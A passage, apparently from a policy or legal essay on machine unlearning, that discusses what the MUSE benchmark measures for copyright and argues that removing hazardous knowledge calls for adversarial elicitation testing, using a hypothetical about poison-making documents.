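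A model's answers to questions about a text matter less for copying, since copyright generally protects how an author expresses facts, not the facts themselves. MUSE still tests them because an owner may also want the knowledge removed. If the retrained model recites a passage that other websites quote, the copying the publisher complained about can continue even though the developer removed the publisher's copy, and a court would have to decide whether it is unlawful.

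For hazardous knowledge, the standard should be a limit on what a user can get the model to do, regardless of the retrained model's score. The test has to include determined attempts to extract the knowledge, such as repeated sampling, prompts that supply some of the missing facts and, if the weights are public, further training. A score of 26% on multiple-choice questions would be encouraging but not sufficient, since that format may not elicit everything the model can produce.

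Suppose the deleted documents explained how to make a poison, and an unlearned model matched the model retrained without them on every question, with both scoring 38%. The developer would have fully met any duty to remove those documents. But the model would still do better than chance by using ordinary chemistry that remains in its training data, and a user might get a dangerous answer from it. Erasing the same documents more thoroughly could not fix this. The developer would have to delete more of the chemistry or suppress the answers.
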